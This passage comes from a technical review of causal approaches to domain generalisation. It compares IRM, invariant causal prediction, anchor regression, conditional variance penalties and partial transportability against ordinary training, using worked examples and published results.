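Swapping the names changed ERM's accuracy by 29.6 points and IRM's by 5.5, so it must have flipped at least that percentage of each model's predictions. IRM's true flip rate could be much higher, up to about 60% given these accuracies, because flips that correct a prediction offset flips that make one wrong. Counting the flips would give the actual rate.

In these cases, IRM succeeded with artificial environments. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM helped earlier researchers little when the environments were naturally occurring genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments to differ in a known bias. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which accompanies a software library for data confounded by their source, adds that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

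Xu and colleagues compared IRM directly with training on interventions. They simulated eight kinds of event, each with its own sound, and two training environments that paired the events with colours in different ways. Their *counterfactual training* adds a penalty whenever the predicted sound changes after the colour does:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| f(x) - x_a \|^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\| f(x) - f(x') \|^2$$

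Here $x$ is the video, $x_a$ is the true sound and $x'$ is the same video with a new colour. The comparison also included group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training group.

| Training method | Error on data like the training set | Error with colour independent of the event |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0813 | 0.0810 |
| IRM | 0.0820 | 0.0816 |
| Group DRO | 0.0769 | 0.0768 |
| Counterfactual training | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

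IRM did not improve on ERM, even with the best of four penalty strengths. But ERM's error did not rise when colour became independent of the event, so in this set-up ERM had no measurable shortcut for IRM to remove. In the paper's other simulations, a model that predicted the sound from colour alone had an error of about 0.18. By the paper's formula, always predicting the average sound for a given distance would give an error of roughly half that. The first three methods had errors near 0.08, which suggests that they had barely learned to tell the events apart. The comparison is strong evidence for counterfactual training in this simulation, but weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a spurious correlation.

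Counterfactual training can also fail if it leaves out a single nuisance. Xu and colleagues gave each event four nuisances, each of which identified the event perfectly. Counterfactual training that covered three of them left the error as high as training that covered none.

The method was also less precise on a real system, a pretrained model called MMAudio that generates sound for videos. Before further training, turning a video grey changed the type of sound in 70.8% of cases. Training the model to ignore changes of colour reduced this to 54.2%, but it also made the model less sensitive to its input in general. Playing a video backwards, which can legitimately change its sound, changed the type of sound in 58.3% of cases before the training and 43.1% afterwards.

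## Do causal approaches to domain generalisation deliver robustness?

IRM is one of many methods for *domain generalisation*, the task of learning from labelled data in several domains (another word for environments) and then predicting in a new domain from which the developer has no data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that this is possible only if something stays the same between domains, so every method has to assume some invariance that nobody can test in advance.

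Causal methods treat the differences between domains as interventions on some of the variables and assume that every other mechanism stays the same. Depending on the method, using this assumption could lead to a smaller change in predictions, a lower worst-case error or both.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) looks for the direct causes of the target. It assumes that the environments may change the inputs but neither act on the target directly nor alter how it responds to its causes. The distribution of the target given all its direct causes is then the same in every environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes the procedure:

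1. For each subset of the inputs, test whether the target has the same distribution given that subset in every training environment.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the inputs that belong to all of them.

If each test rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, ICP's output contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the environments are identical, because the empty subset then usually passes and ICP returns no causes.

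Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is reliable but detects few causal effects. It was tested on yeast data covering the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples each with one gene deleted. ICP found only eight effects of one gene on another, six of which matched strong effects in held-out deletion data.

ICP selects no inputs in the shape-and-colour example. Suppose colour matches the site 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Shape passes the test, but so does the empty subset, because half of the objects have label 1 in both environments. ICP keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes, so it keeps none. This is correct, because the label causes the shape and not the other way round, but a classifier with no inputs is right only half the time. Most image classification is also anti-causal, so it has the same problem.

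ICP selects variables and does not minimise any prediction error. Predicting from *all* the direct causes protects against arbitrarily strong interventions on the inputs, as in the linear example for IRM, but ICP may find only some of those causes.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two causes and two symptoms of a disease. The target is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is the target plus noise, and all the noise has variance 1. The training environments differ only in the first cause, so ICP returns only that cause. In the new domain, both causes and the first symptom shift upwards by $t$. The table gives the mean squared error in the new domain.

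| Inputs | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause only (ICP) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the second symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The ICP predictor ignores the shifted symptom, so changing that symptom has no effect on its output. It still has the highest error in every column because it also leaves out a cause that shifts, so an unchanged prediction does not guarantee a low error. For the predictor that uses everything, raising the first symptom by $t$ changes the prediction by $t/3$, and the shift adds exactly the square of that change, $t^2/9$, to the error.

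### Anchor regression

Anchor regression guards against shifts of limited size. The developer names the *anchors*, which are variables such as the collection site that affect the system but that nothing in the system affects. Let $R_b = Y - X^\top b$ be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$. Anchor regression minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b - \mathbb{E}[R_b \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R_b \mid A]^2\big]$$

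where $A$ is the anchor. The first term measures how errors vary within a site, and the second measures how far the average error at each site is from zero. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares.

In a linear model, this objective equals the worst-case mean squared error over shifts that are in the same directions as the anchors' effects in training and up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large. Suppose a predictor's errors have a variance of 4 within each of two sites and average $+1$ at one site and $-1$ at the other. Its mean squared error is 5. If the sites' effects tripled, that would rise to $4 + 9 = 13$, which is the objective at $\gamma = 9$. Another predictor, with a within-site variance of 6 and site averages of $\pm 0.5$, has a mean squared error of 6.25, which would rise only to 8.25 after the same shift.

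Unlike ICP, anchor regression allows hidden confounders and lets anchors affect the target directly. But a lower value of this worst-case error can come with a larger prediction change. In the shape-and-colour example, with the collection sites as anchors, increasing $\gamma$ from 1 to a very large value raises the coefficient on colour from 0.535 to about 0.81. Colour and label follow the site equally closely, so relying on colour keeps the average error at each site near zero even if the sites' effects grow.

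The method also misses some shifts entirely. If the environments differ only in how often colour matches the site, the average label, colour and shape are the same in each. The second term is then zero for any coefficients, so anchor regression gives the same answer as least squares.

### Penalising variation between pictures of one object

The method in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, does not need recorded domains. It needs some groups of inputs that show the same object with the same label, such as several photographs of one person. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen assume that interventions can change "style" features (nuisance factors) but not core features. They minimise

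$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid Y, \text{ID})\big]$$

where ID identifies the object. For two pictures of an object, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs. The penalty therefore acts on the prediction change itself, although it averages over the variation in the data instead of taking the maximum.

The penalty should also lower the worst-case error. For logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that ordinary training has an infinite worst-case loss under unlimited style shifts. With a strong enough penalty, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, if there are enough grouped images to cover every direction in which style can vary.

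They tested the penalty on photographs of celebrities. One task was to detect glasses, using 20,000 training images in which they had lowered the quality of the photographs of people wearing glasses. Another was to classify gender, using 16,982 images in which most people wearing glasses were men. The groups covered 5,000 images in the first task and 500 in the second.

| Task and nuisance | Training | Error if the correlation holds | Error if it reverses |
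|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, image quality | Ordinary | 2% | 65% |
| Glasses, image quality | With penalty | 13% | 28% |
| Gender, glasses | Ordinary | 2.0% | 38.5% |
| Gender, glasses | With penalty | 5.9% | 24.1% |

The invariance penalty raises error where the nuisance factor still helps predict the label (first column) and lowers it where the correlation is reversed (second column). In the glasses task, error rises by 11 points in the first condition and falls by 37 in the second, so the penalty reduces the total number of mistakes if more than about 23% of future images come from the reversed condition. In the gender task, the threshold is about 21%.

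The prediction change also fell. In the gender task, the variance of the log-odds across test photographs of the same woman dropped from 74 to 1.6, though some of that drop may be due only to the network becoming less confident overall. The penalised glasses detector evidently still used image quality, since its error rose by 15 points when the correlation reversed.

A variant of the glasses task shows that the penalty matters, not just the extra data. The researchers paired each of 5,000 photographs with a copy of itself at a different image quality, which is close to intervening directly on the nuisance factor. Adding the copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference, because glasses were still correlated with low quality. With the penalty, the copies worked better than different photographs of the same person.

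Invariance can improve accuracy even when no shift between training and test data has been deliberately introduced. On five small training sets, each with about 290 photographs of ten people, an invariance penalty cut the error from 18–26% to 15–21%. In a sample that small, many correlations arise by chance, so ignoring them does not reduce accuracy.

### Bounding the error in an unseen domain

*Partial transportability* calculates how high a classifier's error could be in a new domain. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start from data in the training domains and a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between domains. They search all the causal models that fit both for the one in which the classifier makes the most mistakes in the new domain. The causal-network bounds described earlier also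 required the probabilities in the graph to be specified, whereas this method uses the training data for what is known about them.

With discrete variables, the search is over a finite list of functions. A binary variable with one binary cause, for example, can always be 0, always be 1, copy its cause or reverse it, and the unknowns are how often each happens. For images, neural networks replace the list. The researchers also turned the bound into a training method, *causal robust optimisation*, which finds the worst domain for the current classifier, adds data from that domain, retrains and repeats.

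One of their examples shows why using only the causes of the label can be a mistake. The label has ten causes and one stable effect, and an unstable feature shares a hidden cause with the label.

| Inputs | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

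The causal classifier's error is constant, but it is about five times that of the classifier that uses the effect. The effect, like shape in the shape-and-colour example, is safe to use because the label always produces it in the same way.

The bound on worst-case error is exact in theory, but the search for the worst domain is only approximate, and an incomplete search makes the bound too low. The search gave worst-case errors of about 90% for the first classifier and 5% for the third, but the example's equations allow 100% and 10%. The unstable feature could mislead the first classifier every time, and the third in the 10% of cases where the effect copies the unstable feature instead of the label. People who rely on the bound could therefore overestimate a classifier's robustness.

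On coloured digits, the estimated worst-case errors were 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO, 65% for IRM and about 25% for causal robust optimisation. A greyscale classifier also had 25%. A classifier with an error that low can make almost no use of colour, so the prediction change must be small here too. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their method received a diagram showing that colour might change. IRM's error may also partly reflect tuning, since the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for their own IRM network imply a worst-case error of about 34%.

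### How well ordinary training does

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. They ran nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each combination of algorithm and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out domains.

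| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average. With a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets with a listed comparison. The 2020 result was sobering, but it provides little evidence about ICP, anchor regression or the conditional variance penalty, which were not among the nine algorithms.

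*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) makes a more direct comparison, on tabular data, between predictors given only causal features and predictors given all available features. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite it as evidence that causal predictors often fail to beat ERM and can do worse, even when the test environments differ substantially from the training environments.

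Defenders of causal methods reasonably reply that many of these test sets never changed the spurious correlation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain affects the relation between image and label. In the other six, it probably changes only how the images look. The audit of misspecified benchmarks supports this reply, and *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* found that the relation between non-causal features and the outcome hardly changed in Nastl and Hardt's datasets.

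The Colored MNIST results support this reply only when the researchers chose settings with images from the hidden domain. IRM's accuracy was then 70.2% and ERM's was 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was on average 1.8 points worse than ERM, so its small overall lead came entirely from the one dataset where the correlation shifted. When the researchers chose settings with held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. Those images contain the same correlation as the training images, so classifiers that use colour do well on them. Kamath and colleagues also had trouble choosing IRM's settings without data from the test environment.

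The reply is therefore right that these benchmarks don't show that causal methods fail. Neither study measured how far predictions change under an intervention, and a method could have greatly reduced that change without affecting its score. But the reply isn't evidence that the methods work. That evidence comes mostly from experiments with planted correlations, such as those on photographs of celebrities. If natural shifts rarely break the correlations that classifiers use, a user who only wants fewer mistakes has little to gain from invariance.

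### When the invariant features can be learned

Even if the correlation varies between environments, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct datasets in which a single combination of features is both predictive and invariant. An exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate amount of data, but the paper proves that no fast algorithm can, assuming that a related problem of finding a few relevant variables among many is hard. The proof needs only two environments. This is a worst-case result about artificial data, and the paper lists kinds of structure that make the task easy.

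The amount of data required depends on how much the environments differ. In a linear model where the label shifts the nuisance features by different amounts in each environment, it grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ now measures the largest difference between environments in a nuisance feature's average. Halving that difference quadruples the data required, as long as the environments vary in every nuisance direction, and no amount of data is enough if the environments are identical.

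In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20% to 100%. Guessing would find 20%. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

The evidence from real images is less clear. This table gives worst-group accuracy on two standard datasets:

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
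|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | strong | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | removed | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | strong | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | removed | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Zhou and colleagues label these conditions low and high diversity, but the second condition removes the bias instead of making it vary more between environments. ERM improves most, as expected once the spurious correlation is gone. In the table, IRM and group DRO do help more when the correlation is strong. On coloured digits, IRM also beat ERM by 7 points in worst-group accuracy when the environments did not differ. According to the paper's theory, IRM cannot have learned the invariance from such data, so the advantage must have another source.

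### When an unstable feature is worth using

A few labelled examples from the new domain can show whether an invariant predictor does better there than one that uses every feature. In the example with two causes and two symptoms, the predictor that uses every feature beats the best invariant one until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed to choose between two such predictors is inversely proportional to the difference between their errors, and that no algorithm can choose reliably with fewer. Their method also needs a minimum number of examples that depends on the number of features.

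Choosing correctly is therefore easier when the shift is large. The two errors differ by 0.83 at $t = 3$ but by only 0.02 at $t = 1.3$, where choosing correctly takes about 40 times as many examples, though a wrong choice there also raises the error only slightly.

Their procedure trains a predictor on each candidate set of features in the old domains, discards the predictors that disagree too much with one trained only on the new examples, and then narrows down the rest. In simulations of this example, it did well under small and large shifts with only four new examples. Under medium shifts it did worse than the invariant predictor, but using eight new examples removed much of that disadvantage.

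Zuo and Wang study a different reason to keep an unstable feature, which is that it may stand in for a cause nobody recorded. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a hidden cause, a recorded cause and noise. A third variable, the *proxy*, equals the hidden cause minus the recorded one, plus noise. Each cause and noise term has variance 1. If both predictors are fitted to plenty of undisturbed data, their mean squared errors follow from these equations:

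| Change in the new domain | Recorded cause only | Recorded cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hidden cause rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in the proxy | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 16 in the proxy | 2 | 5.5 |

The causal predictor makes large errors when the hidden cause shifts, because it has no information about that cause. Using the proxy removes much of this error, but makes predictions worse when the proxy's measurement becomes unreliable. Raising the proxy by 1 raises the second predictor's output by 0.5 in every domain. A tester who had classed the proxy as a nuisance factor would therefore rate that predictor as less robust in every row, including the two where its errors are smaller.

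Zuo and Wang's method chooses the features for each new domain using unlabelled inputs from that domain, which is slightly more than strict domain generalisation allows, since it permits no data from the new domain. For example, if a proxy feature becomes noisier, its variance rises, and a rule learned from earlier environments can use that change to drop the feature. The method beat fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census income data were small.

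It cannot work when two shifts change the inputs in the same way but require different features. For example, suppose colour's agreement with the label falls from 82% to 18%. Shape and colour then agree on 34% of the objects instead of 66%, a change that can be detected without labels. But they also agree on 34% if colour's agreement with the label stays at 82% and shape's falls from 75% to 25%. The first shift is a reason to stop using colour and the second is a reason to stop using shape, but the unlabelled images are the same in both cases.
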